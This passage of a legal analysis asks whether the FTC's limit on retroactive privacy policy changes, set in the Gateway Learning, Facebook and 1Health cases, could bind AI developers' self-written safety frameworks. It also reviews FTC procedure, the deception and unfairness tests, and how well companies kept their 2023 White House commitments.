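# FTC limits on retroactive privacy policy changes as a precedent for AI safety policies

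## FTC consumer protection law and AI developers' safety policies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a United States government agency, describes its two main jobs as protecting competition and protecting consumers. Since 2004, it has treated it as unlawful for a company to break the promises in its privacy policy by applying a materially weaker policy to personal data it has already collected, without asking the people who supplied the data. The best-known cases are those against Gateway Learning and Facebook.

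Developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also make public promises in their safety policies. Each policy sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests its models for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Developers write these policies themselves and amend them without outside approval. No published FTC case has extended the privacy rule to a safety policy, and it is legally unsettled whether the FTC could do so.

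The privacy cases rest on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices ..." Congress left those words broad, and the FTC has mostly defined them case by case. It can also issue general rules, but only against practices it has reason to believe are prevalent, and only after hearings at which interested parties may cross-examine. Since only a dozen or so companies publish safety policies, the question seems more likely to arise in a case against a single developer.

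### How an FTC case proceeds

A case begins with an investigation, which the FTC generally keeps non-public. According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), staff who suspect an unfair or deceptive practice must use a civil investigative demand rather than an ordinary subpoena. The demand can require a company to hand over documents, give oral testimony and answer questions in writing. The company may petition the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal district court for an order.

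On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Curi's one unnamed source said the FTC wanted marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands but would not discuss the investigation, which began that summer. On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The request for marketing materials fits a deception inquiry, because companies make claims to their customers in marketing. But an investigation is well short of an accusation, and Curi's source for the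 document demands did not mention amendments to safety policies.

To go further, the Commission needs "reason to believe" that a company is breaking or has broken the law. It can then issue a complaint and try the case before an administrative law judge, or seek an injunction in federal district court.

Many companies prefer to settle rather than fight. A company that settles an administrative complaint accepts a binding FTC order, called a consent order, usually without admitting a violation, and gives up its right to have a court review the order. The FTC takes public comment on the proposed settlement, normally for 30 days, before deciding whether to make it final. When a case settles this way, no judge rules on whether the FTC interpreted Section 5 correctly. This affects how much weight the privacy cases can carry, because Gateway Learning and Facebook both settled.

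If the company contests the complaint, an administrative law judge holds a hearing much like a trial and issues an initial decision. Either side may appeal to the full Commission, which also issued the complaint. If the company loses there, it can take the case to a federal court of appeals, and the side that loses in that court can ask the Supreme Court to hear it. Once an order is final, the company can face civil penalties for violating it.

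### The deception test

The FTC still uses a definition of deception that it set out more than forty years ago, in a letter to the chairman of a congressional committee. Under this policy statement, the FTC (1983) will find a practice deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
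3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it.

Suppose a mail-order company prints a money-back guarantee in its catalogue but is slow to give refunds when customers ask for them. The guarantee is a representation that a reasonable shopper would believe. It is material because people are more willing to buy something they have not seen if they can get their money back. The FTC brought a case of this kind against Skylark Originals in the early 1970s. The problem was the company's later conduct rather than the wording of the guarantee, so the example is more useful here than an ordinary false advertisement.

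The second condition protects companies from far-fetched readings. In a 1963 decision, the Commission observed that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but that a baker does not legally deceive anyone by selling American-made pastry under that name. The FTC also adjusts the test to the audience, judging a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. This adjustment could matter for a long technical document that few ordinary customers read.

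The FTC also does not usually pursue vague boasts that amount to "puffing", exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. A developer's claim to be deeply committed to safety is probably close to puffing. A promise to withhold a model until particular safeguards are in place is much more definite.

### Why the FTC need not prove reliance

A private plaintiff suing for fraud normally has to prove reliance, meaning that they acted on the false statement in a way they otherwise would not have. The FTC does not have to prove reliance, because under its 1983 statement a claim can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead people, even if it misled no one. The FTC must show that a claim is material, but "need not prove actual injury to consumers", as Lesley Fair wrote in a 2019 outline published by NYIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers in New York.

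The FTC considers a promise material if it was likely to influence customers. Materiality takes the place of reliance in a private suit, so the FTC doesn't have to find a customer who read the promise and bought because of it. If the promise was material, the FTC treats injury as likely too, reasoning that people would have chosen differently had they known the truth. The 1983 statement even calls injury and materiality "different names for the same concept".

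The FTC often does not need separate evidence that a claim is material. It presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that a business would not pay to advertise something its customers did not care about. It also presumes that claims are material if they significantly involve health or safety. A company can offer evidence to rebut these presumptions. If no presumption applies, the FTC may have to produce evidence of materiality, such as a reliable consumer survey or proof that products with the advertised feature sell for more.

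It is unclear whether the FTC could presume that written commitments in a safety policy are material, even though they appear to be express claims about safety. One of the FTC's authorities for presuming that safety claims are material is a case against the tyre maker Firestone, and people who buy unsafe tyres are usually among those endangered by them. Many of the dangers in a safety policy, such as help with building a biological weapon, would fall mainly on people who never bought anything from the developer. The 1983 statement concerns what matters to consumers when they choose and use products, and it does not settle how much they care about risks to strangers.

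### The unfairness test

An unfair practice can violate Section 5 even if it misleads no one. Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Home insulation is an everyday example. In the 1970s, a homeowner comparing two products could not reliably tell which would keep more heat in, because the industry had no standard way to measure it. The FTC responded in 1979 with a rule requiring sellers to test insulation in a specified way and disclose the result in their advertising. It based the general duty to disclose on unfairness, because a seller could stay silent without deceiving anyone and still leave the buyer unable to compare products. The rule predates the current statutory wording on unfairness but fits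 it. Buyers lose money on poor insulation, they cannot protect themselves by shopping carefully, and it is hard to see what they gain from not having the test result.

To prove deception, the FTC must show a misleading claim, omission or practice, but it does not have to weigh harms against benefits. It can prove unfairness without a misleading claim, but must then show a substantial injury, actual or likely, that the benefits do not outweigh. The unfairness test is clearly useful when a company changes its terms late, because people can avoid a bad policy they read in advance but not one the company adopts after it already has their data.

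### What a safety policy contains

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete recent survey of these documents, which it calls Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. Developers began publishing them in 2023. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 developers each promised to produce one, and 12 companies published or updated theirs during 2025.

Most of the documents cover three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattack skills, and the ability to act autonomously in dangerous ways. The typical policy centers on what Bengio and colleagues call an if-then commitment. The developer names a capability threshold in advance and states what it will do if a model reaches it. For instance, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the developer will tighten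 security around the model, restrict how people can use it and monitor that use in real time.

In 2025, these commitments led several developers to apply stronger safeguards as a precaution. Each announced either that a new model had triggered an early warning or that the developer could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold.

Bengio and colleagues compared versions of the policies, some of which bind the company much more firmly than others.

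| Developer and document | Dangers covered | What follows at the higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | At "High", security controls and safeguards; at "Critical", a halt to further development until specified safeguards are in place |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Weapons of mass destruction, autonomous AI research; cyber operations under assessment | Deployment and security standards that rise with each level; levels above the third not yet defined |
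| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | Cybersecurity, biological risks | At "High", no release; at "Critical", a stop to development |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations, advanced autonomy | At "High" or "Critical", further review and mitigations |

The last column matters most to a lawyer. An outsider could catch a company breaking a "do not release" promise, but "further review" leaves so much to the company's judgment that it would be hard to say when the company had breached the commitment, or even weakened it.

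Outsiders have few ways to check whether developers follow their safety policies. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of compliance, and they cite research showing that companies kept some earlier voluntary commitments and neglected others. Governments have started to regulate these policies. California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports, and the European Union has its own obligations for the most advanced models. However, developers still choose most of what their safety policies contain.

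Federal policy in the United States has continued to favour that arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord on self-policing (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, bring in an independent external auditor and set up board committees to evaluate the auditors' reports. An outside auditor would fill part of the gap that Bengio and colleagues identified, but the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text defers the question of whether to make the steps law.

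Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the central weakness of developers' self-written safety policies is that the same company defines the risks, judges whether it has met its own standards and changes the standards when it likes. His main example is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025. Outside observers thought the revision weakened several commitments, and Rost writes that no external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. He acknowledges that his ratings of AI governance arrangements are one analyst's judgments, but there is little doubt that developers write and amend their own policies. His claim that nobody can impose consequences is less secure, because the FTC could do so if Section 5 applies to safety policies.

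The privacy rule would not forbid every amendment. It targets retroactive changes, in which a company applies new terms to something people handed over or bought under the old ones. It largely leaves alone prospective changes, which affect only what happens after the announcement. With personal data the distinction is fairly easy to draw, because the company collected the data either before the change or after it. A safety policy has no such stock of records, but a business may have built its product on a developer's model while the old commitments stood, and a subscriber may have paid for a year in advance. These cases raise the question of whether the limit on rewriting a privacy promise after collecting data would also apply to rewriting a safety promise after people have acted on it.

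## The FTC's cases against retroactive privacy policy changes

Section 5 does not mention privacy policies. The FTC developed its limit on retroactive changes in three settled cases against Gateway Learning in 2004, Facebook in 2012 and the genetic testing company 1Health in 2023. The limit is therefore only as clear as the complaints and orders in those cases, which differ on some important points, including whether a company breaks the law only once it uses old data under its new terms.

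### Gateway Learning

Gateway Learning, a California company, sold "Hooked on Phonics" reading and maths products to parents. When parents bought from its website, it collected their names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and purchase histories, along with each child's age and gender. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Gateway's privacy policy of 6 December 2001 made three promises about this information:

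- Gateway would not "sell, rent or loan" it to third parties without the customer's explicit consent. The only exception was for firms, such as card processors and shippers, that needed it to provide a service.
- Gateway would not give any third party information about children under 13 "for any purpose whatsoever".
- If Gateway made a material change to its practices, it would notify customers on the site or by email, and they could then opt out by sending an email.

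In April 2003, Gateway began renting the information to marketers without asking its customers. Gateway included the age range and gender of customers' children so that marketers could target the parents, who then received direct mail and telemarketing calls. Gateway rewrote its policy about two months after the rentals began.

| Period in 2003 | Policy on the website | What Gateway did |
|---|---|---|
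| April to 19 June | No rental without explicit consent | Rented customer data to marketers |
| 20 June to about 1 July | Names, addresses and phone numbers may go to "reputable companies" unless the customer opts out | Kept renting data it had collected under the old policy |
| From about 1 July | Same as from 20 June, with a further revision on 17 July | Suspended rentals of data from the website |

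Gateway earned about $4,608 from the rentals. Every customer whose data it rented had supplied that data while the old promise stood.

The FTC brought three charges. The simplest was that Gateway's promises not to share information were false or misleading. Gateway had told parents that it would not rent their details without consent or pass on anything about young children, and it did both. This is ordinary deception, which a company can commit without changing its privacy policy.

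In the new charge, the FTC alleged that Gateway had posted material changes to its privacy policy that were inconsistent with its original promise, and had then applied them retroactively to information it already held. The FTC called this practice unfair rather than deceptive. It did not explain why, but the dates suggest a reason. From 20 June, the website told visitors, accurately, that Gateway might share parents' names, addresses and phone numbers. If deception had been the only charge, Gateway could have argued that it stopped misleading people about this that day. That argument would not answer a charge of unfairness, which depends on how Gateway treated people who had already handed over their data.

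In the complaint, the FTC supported the unfairness charge only by repeating the wording of the statutory test. In its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, a short explanation published with the settlement, the FTC identified the injury as unwanted direct mail and telemarketing calls. That is a slight harm, and the FTC did not allege that any customer had lost money.

The claim that parents could not avoid the injury is more convincing. They had already given Gateway their details, and Gateway did not tell them that the terms had changed. The revised policy let them opt out, but only parents who happened to reread it would have known to do so. Gateway had advised customers in 2001 to "check this privacy policy for changes", but the FTC evidently did not think this advice made customers responsible for noticing changes.

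The remaining charge, also for deception, was that Gateway had broken its promise to notify customers of material changes on its site or by email. Gateway had posted the new policy on its site, but the FTC alleged that this was not notice, because nothing on the site showed that the policy had materially changed or which parts were different. When Gateway revised the policy again on 17 July, it added the date of the update to the link. A company that had never promised notice could not face this charge, but it could still face the one about applying new terms to old data.

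Gateway settled without admitting a violation. Part II of the FTC's *Decision and Order* of 10 September 2004 barred Gateway from disclosing to any third party the information it had collected on its website before 20 June 2003, unless the customer gave opt-in consent. Part III required the same consent before Gateway could apply any future material change in its privacy policy to information it had collected before posting the change. The order also prohibited misrepresentations about data and required Gateway to pay the $4,608 to the US Treasury. It was due to end in September 2024.

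Gateway could apply its revised policy to new data. Suppose one parent bought a reading course in May 2003 and another bought one that August. Gateway could not rent out the first parent's address until she agreed. It could rent out the second parent's address under the revised policy, as long as the policy was accurate and she had not opted out. Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau at the time, said in the FTC press release, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played."

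The order was stricter than Gateway's own promise. In 2001, Gateway had offered customers only a chance to opt out of future changes, so it could have treated silence as agreement. The FTC required opt-in consent instead. During the public comment period, Visa asked the FTC to confirm that the order did not change a separate federal law on financial privacy, which lets a bank send customers a revised notice and then share their data in a new way unless they opt out.

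In its reply, the FTC (2004) confirmed that the order did not interpret or alter the financial privacy rules. After listing Gateway's alleged misrepresentations and its retroactive changes, the FTC added that opt-in consent was "appropriate under these circumstances". This claim is narrower than Beales's slogan, and it leaves open whether a company with a better record could have satisfied Section 5 without opt-in consent by writing to every customer and giving them an easy way to refuse.

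The FTC described Gateway as its first case about a company's material change to its privacy policy, and the commissioners accepted the settlement 5-0. The FTC had already applied the same idea in the 1980s, when it acted against the pest-control company Orkin for raising annual fees it had promised to keep fixed.

### Facebook

The next major case was against Facebook, a far larger company with about 900 million users by March 2012. Facebook gave users privacy settings for choosing who could see each part of their profile, and told them they could use these to "control who can see" their information. In its *Complaint* against Facebook, the FTC treated these settings as a promise, like the written one in Gateway.

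On about 19 November 2009, Facebook changed its privacy policy to classify some information as "publicly available". This information included a user's name, profile picture, gender, friend list and networks, as well as the Pages (of organisations or celebrities, for instance) that the user had chosen to follow. On about 8 December, Facebook began changing the site to match, and in doing so it overrode choices that users had already made:

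- Apps on Facebook, such as games and quizzes by outside companies, could collect information about the friends of the people who used them. About 586,241 users had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their profile. After the change, the apps could see everything that Facebook now classified as public.
- Users who had limited who could see their friend list lost that limit. Facebook soon brought the setting back, but the FTC alleged that it was "effectively hidden".
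- About 2.5 million users had allowed anyone to find them in a search but had hidden their profile picture. They could no longer hide it.

Unlike Gateway, which had told its customers nothing, Facebook made every user click through several pages of explanation, known as the Privacy Wizard. The opening page promised "more control" and said that some information, such as a user's name and current city, would be public. Users then chose between Facebook's recommended settings and their "Old Settings" for ten types of information, but even someone who chose "Old Settings" every time could end up with a public friend list. The FTC alleged that the Wizard did not adequately disclose that users could no longer restrict the newly public categories or that Facebook would override their existing restrictions.

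The FTC alleged much more serious harms than in Gateway, including threats to users' "health and safety". A stranger might work out roughly where someone lived from the cities of their friends and the local organisations they followed, and make unwelcome contact. A friend list could reveal a person's political views, sexual orientation or business relationships to a prospective employer, a government or a competitor. Pages could expose controversial opinions, and some profile pictures users had hidden were embarrassing or political. The FTC mostly described these harms as risks and exposures. It did not identify a particular user who had suffered, and none of the alleged harms was financial.

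Of the eight counts in the complaint, Counts 2 and 3 concerned the December changes. Count 2 alleged deception, because Facebook had told users that they were getting more control and could keep their old settings but had left out facts that would have mattered to them. Count 3 alleged unfairness, and the FTC made four claims in it:

1. Facebook made public some profile information that users had previously been able to restrict, and so "materially changed its promises that users could keep such information private".
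2. It retroactively applied these changes to personal information it had already collected.
3. It did so without users' informed consent.
4. The practice met all three conditions of the unfairness test.

Clearer disclosure in the Wizard would have greatly weakened Count 2. It would not necessarily have defeated Count 3, because users could not refuse the change to their friend lists or profile pictures, and telling them about it would not have secured their consent.

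Facebook agreed to a settlement in November 2011, and the FTC made it final on 27 July 2012, with one commissioner dissenting and another not participating. Part II of the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) requires Facebook to notify a user and then get their consent before sharing their restricted information with a third party in a way that materially exceeds their privacy settings. The notice must state what kinds of information Facebook will share, with whom, and that the sharing exceeds the user's settings. It must also be clear and prominent, and separate from the privacy policy or any similar document. The order requires "affirmative express consent", which means opt-in consent.

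Facebook does not need a user's consent to give information to a service provider that uses it only on Facebook's behalf, or to a recipient that uses it only as reasonably necessary to comply with the law. It also generally does not need consent when a friend who can already see the information shares it.

During the public comment period, a commenter named David Argentar suggested that Facebook should give users 30 days' notice of any change to its privacy policy. In its *Letters to Commenters* (2012), the FTC replied that the order "goes further than requiring advance notice alone", because Facebook had allegedly changed users' settings retroactively without their consent. Companies often do what Argentar proposed, announcing a change and the date it takes effect. After a violation of this kind, the FTC did not consider such notice enough for information a company already held.

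The FTC's *Facebook, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011) describes Part II as covering "previously-collected information". But unlike the Gateway order, Part II has no cut-off date. It applies whenever Facebook wants to go beyond a user's setting, so it also protects a photo that a user uploads years later and restricts to friends. Facebook still appears free to stop offering a setting for information that users have not yet supplied. In the same analysis, the FTC took its definition of "material" from its policy statement on deception, so it uses the same standard to judge whether a change is serious enough to matter.

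Facebook paid no penalty in 2012, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated this order, according to the FTC (2019).

### 1Health

1Health.io, called Vitagene until October 2020, sold DNA test kits. Customers mailed in a saliva sample and answered questions about their health and family history. The company sent back reports on their ancestry and their risk of conditions such as obesity and blood clots. A package cost between $29 and $259.

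The company advertised its privacy practices heavily. The FTC's *1Health Complaint* reproduces the company's web pages, with pictures of padlocks and lines such as "Your health information is yours, and yours only." On one page, the company promised not to share customers' information with any third party without their explicit consent. From at least 2017 until April 2020, its privacy policy allowed sharing only in limited circumstances, such as with a customer's doctor at the customer's direction or with the laboratory that analysed the samples.

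In April and December 2020, the company published new policies with much broader terms. It could now share personal information with pharmacies, supermarket chains and makers of nutritional supplements so they could promote their products to its customers. It could also share information with third parties for their own marketing unless a customer opted out. The new terms applied to all customers, including those who had bought a kit before April 2020 and nothing since. The company posted the policies on its website but did not otherwise notify these earlier customers or ask for their consent.

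Count V of the complaint alleged that this was unfair, and it went beyond the earlier cases in two ways.

First, 1Health had only rewritten its privacy policy and had not shared anything under the new terms, whereas Gateway had rented out its customers' addresses and Facebook had exposed its users' friend lists. The FTC acknowledged in the complaint that 1Health had "not yet implemented" the broader sharing, but added that the company could do so at any time without further notice. The FTC repeated the point in its *Vitagene, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2023).

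It is not obvious how an unused policy could injure anyone. The statute covers practices that are "likely to cause" substantial injury, and the FTC argued that unauthorised access to health and genetic information can lead to discrimination or to economic or reputational harm. But no such access had happened, at least under these terms. The complaint is also not entirely consistent, since the heading for Count V refers to the "adoption" of retroactive changes, while the text beneath attributes the injury to their "retroactive application". If 1Health had fought the case, it could have argued that an injury is not likely until a company has some plan to share the data. The FTC could have replied that a company usually has a reason for giving itself permission to share data with supermarkets. 1Health settled, so no judge had to decide.

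Second, 1Health had reserved the right to change its terms. The old policy, quoted in the FTC's complaint, said the company could change the policy at any time and would give notice of material changes by posting the new version or through its services. A sentence in capital letters added that anyone who used the services after a change took effect agreed to the new policy. Unlike Gateway, which had broken its promise about notice, 1Health had arguably kept its promise by posting the new policies. The FTC did not charge 1Health with breaking a promise to notify, but still alleged that the retroactive changes were unfair.

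The FTC did not explain in the complaint why the clause failed to protect the company. One likely reason is that the clause could not cover everyone. A customer who bought one kit in 2018 and never returned had not used the services after the change, so she had not agreed to the new terms even under the clause. For customers who did return, it is reasonable to infer from Count V that the FTC did not consider using a website to be meaningful consent to new terms they probably had not seen.

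The FTC also used 1Health's own marketing as evidence that customers cared who saw their information, which made the change material. The company had advertised its kits with prominent promises about privacy, and the FTC reasoned that it would hardly have done so unless it understood that customers considered those promises important.

In the FTC's press release announcing the settlement, Samuel Levine, then head of its consumer protection bureau, said without qualification that the law bars a company from "unilaterally applying material privacy policy changes" to data it already holds. The Commission approved the final order 3–0 in September 2023. 1Health had to pay $75,000 and obtain affirmative express consent before sharing health data with third parties. According to the FTC, the consent requirement covers data that customers supplied both before and after the 2020 changes.

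In that respect, the order is stricter than Gateway's, which didn't restrict the use of new data. That doesn't mean the rule itself now covers new data. 1Health also faced four deception charges, over its claims about security, the separation of DNA results from names, the deletion of data and the destruction of saliva samples. It had left the health reports or genetic data of more than 2,600 people publicly accessible online. A settlement can impose more on one company than the law requires of others, and neither the $75,000 nor the broad consent requirement can be traced to Count V alone.

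Some lawyers considered the case an expansion of the FTC's power. In *FTC Announces Enforcement Action Against 1Health.io for Inadequate Protection of Genetic Data* (2023), the law firm WilmerHale wrote that the FTC had historically treated retroactive changes as potentially deceptive and was now labelling more practices "unfair". That history is wrong, because the FTC had alleged unfairness over retroactive changes in both Gateway and Facebook. WilmerHale more accurately noted that the FTC had not brought a case of this kind recently. The new element in 1Health was a charge over terms that the company had not yet used.

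### The February 2024 guidance on AI training

On 13 February 2024, the FTC published a blog post warning companies against quietly changing their terms to use customers' data for AI development. It observed that companies building AI products want more data and that their own users are the most convenient source. Many of these companies had already promised to protect that data, so they might be tempted to rewrite their promises.

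The post states the rule in two versions, one cautious and one much stronger. In the cautious version, it "may be unfair or deceptive" for a company to adopt more permissive practices, such as using customers' data for AI training, and to disclose this only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment". This would mainly worry companies that hide their changes. In the stronger version, a business that makes privacy promises to its users "cannot then unilaterally renege" on them once it has their data. Even a well-publicised change would then be unlawful if the company applied it to old data without consent. The stronger version fits the Facebook case better, because Facebook had announced its changes to every user.

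In the post, the FTC cited Gateway and 1Health and added that a company may attract people with good privacy terms, then abandon those terms once its users would find it hard to switch to another digital service. This is relevant to whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the injury, which is part of the unfairness test. A user can close an account after a bad change, but may lose years of messages or contacts, and closing it does not take back data the company has already used to train a model.

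The guidance on quiet changes was still on the FTC's website on 30 May 2026, but the FTC has removed several posts about AI from the same period, when Lina Khan chaired it during the Biden administration. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reported, citing Wired, that at least three were gone by October 2025, including one on AI models whose weights anyone can download.

Privacy lawyers also continued to treat the FTC's warning about retroactive changes as current. In slides from November 2025, the Privacy + Security Academy (2025) sorted earlier FTC guidance on AI into "In" and "Out" under the new leadership. It marked the warning "In" and guidance on biased or discriminatory AI "Out". Freeman and Bowling (2026), in *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond*, still listed the warning in May 2026, although they noted that the FTC had withdrawn much of the guidance on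 its business blog. These are practitioners' judgments about what the agency will do, though informed ones. The post did not create the rule, and the three complaints and orders would remain if the FTC deleted it.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

The FTC does not appear to have brought a new case over a retroactive privacy policy change in 2025 or 2026. It has continued to pursue companies for breaking privacy promises that were still in force.

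The clearest example is the FTC's case against the dating service OkCupid. According to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), the FTC alleged that OkCupid gave the AI company Clarifai access to millions of users' information, including photos and locations. OkCupid's privacy policy named the kinds of organisation that could receive such information, and Clarifai did not fit any of them. OkCupid's founders had allegedly invested in Clarifai, which neither paid for the data nor provided any service in return. The FTC proposed a settlement on 30 March 2026, which Venable described as the first privacy action under Section 5 since Andrew Ferguson became chairman in January 2025.

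In the OkCupid case, as in the first charge against Gateway, the company allegedly did something its policy ruled out. If OkCupid had first amended the policy to permit the transfer and then handed over photos it already had, the FTC would also have needed the charge about old data. The FTC and two states also sued a telehealth provider on 29 July 2026. The *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026) summarised the privacy allegations, which were that the provider misrepresented its policy and shared health information with advertising platforms, and did not mention a rewritten policy.

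Ferguson's own statements suggest that he accepts at least part of the principle. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, a buyer might have acquired its customers' DNA data. Ferguson argued in a letter that users had relied on the company's privacy promises when they supplied that data, and that any buyer should agree to be bound by 23andMe's privacy policies, "including as to any changes it subsequently makes". MLex's *US FTC's Ferguson warns 23andMe to maintain privacy protections amid bankruptcy* (2025) quotes his view that "these types of promises to consumers must be kept". The letter was not an enforcement action, but it applies the same basic idea as the Gateway case, that a promise a company makes when it collects data continues to apply to that data.

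It is harder to tell whether the current FTC would use unfairness to enforce that idea. Freeman and Bowling observe that Republican commissioners tend to use unfairness more sparingly than Democrats, and OkCupid was a pure deception case. But Ferguson supported some unfairness charges in December 2024, when he was a commissioner but not yet chairman. The FTC had accused two data brokers, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, of selling records of people's precise movements. Ferguson agreed that selling these records without meaningful consent was unfair, but he dissented from charges that it was unfair to sort people into sensitive categories or to keep data indefinitely.

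His distinction between these charges favors the rule. He accepted the unfairness charges where people had not consented to what a company did with information about them, and a retroactive change is a problem for the same reason. But his reasoning depended partly on the unusual sensitivity of precise location records. He might not bring a case over something as minor as Gateway's mailing lists, or over a policy that a company had never used.

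The FTC has also continued to require real consent in its orders. In January 2026, it finalised an order against General Motors and its subsidiary OnStar, which had allegedly collected and sold data on where and how people drove without adequate notice or consent. According to Freeman and Bowling, the companies must now obtain affirmative express consent before collecting or sharing such data, and may not infer consent from silence. The FTC took a similar approach to disclosure in a proposed 2026 policy statement on AI. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that an AI company can tell users that its system prioritises objectives they would not expect, but cannot bury this in its terms of service. Neither document is about retroactive changes, but both make it harder to argue that users have agreed to new terms that a company quietly posted.

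### The rule

The rule applies when a company collects personal information under a promise about how it will use or share it, then materially changes the promise and applies the change to information it already holds. The promise may be in a written policy or in the company's privacy settings. On the FTC's theory in 1Health, publishing terms that cover old data is enough to trigger the rule, even if the company has not yet acted on them. The company must get consent from the people concerned before applying the change. All three orders require opt-in consent, so a company could not satisfy them by posting a new policy and treating silence or continued use as agreement. No court has decided whether Section 5 always requires opt-in consent. The company may still make changes that are not material. It may also apply weaker terms to information it collects after posting them, as long as the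 new policy is accurate and the company keeps any promise to give notice.

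## Three views on whether the rule extends to AI safety policies

Few people have written about whether the FTC's limit on retroactive privacy changes extends to AI safety policies. Most of the published arguments are about related questions, such as whether the FTC can punish a developer for breaking a safety promise that is still in force. These arguments support three positions. The first is that public safety commitments bind a developer just as privacy promises do. The second is that a safety policy describes current plans, which the developer may revise. The third is that a developer may change its policy as long as it publishes and explains the change.

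### Safety commitments as binding promises

On 21 July 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments on AI. Advocacy groups and some members of Congress called this a good first step but wanted enforceable rules. The law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"* (2023) that the FTC could already enforce the commitments.

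The firm first argues that the companies made their promises publicly. Senior officials from each company affirmed the commitments at the White House, and several companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, repeated or explained them on their websites. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, whether the promise appears in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum.

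The company may also have made the promise voluntarily. Kelley Drye's main precedent is the US-EU Safe Harbor and its successor, Privacy Shield, which governed transfers of Europeans' personal data to the United States. An American company could join by publicly declaring that it would follow a set of privacy principles. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply. It has also challenged false claims to follow the advertising industry's own codes.

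This comparison counters the objection that voluntary commitments are unenforceable by nature. It is weaker on timing, because a company that falsely claims to comply with Privacy Shield is misstating what it does now, whereas many of the AI commitments are about what a company will do later. For those, the closer precedent is the simplest charge against Gateway, that it rented out its customers' details after promising not to.

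Kelley Drye conceded that many of the commitments were vague and that some described what the companies were already doing. But it thought at least some were definite enough to enforce immediately, such as the promises to test models for listed risks and to report publicly on their capabilities and limitations. The FTC would judge the vaguer ones by the overall impression they made on an ordinary consumer, rather than reading them as a contracts lawyer would. According to the firm, the FTC has brought hundreds of cases over opaque privacy policies this way, though most of its privacy cases ended in settlements.

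Under Lina Khan, the FTC similarly warned companies that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. That warning was mainly about customers' data. In July 2026, the FTC's current leadership proposed a policy statement saying that AI products are not exempt from Section 5, as Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* adds that the FTC quoted AI companies' marketing as evidence of what they had represented to consumers. The proposal is about companies that secretly steer their models' answers, so it does not cover safety policies, but it suggests that the current FTC is willing to hold developers to their public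 descriptions of their products.

### Whether companies kept the 2023 commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the text of the eight commitments. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined how well all 16 companies had kept the commitments.

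They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording, which gave them 480 scores to assign. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item independently, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
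| Test models for dangerous capabilities and other risks, using internal and outside testers | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft | 23% |
| Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses | 64% |
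| Prioritise research on bias, privacy and other risks to society | 55% |
| Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |

The average company scored 53% across the 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The highest figure in the table is somewhat misleading, because half the companies made no audio or image models and so passed automatically. Model weights had the lowest average, but the exact figure is uncertain. Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in their introduction, where they count Palantir among the companies that scored zero, but they give Palantir full marks in their table.

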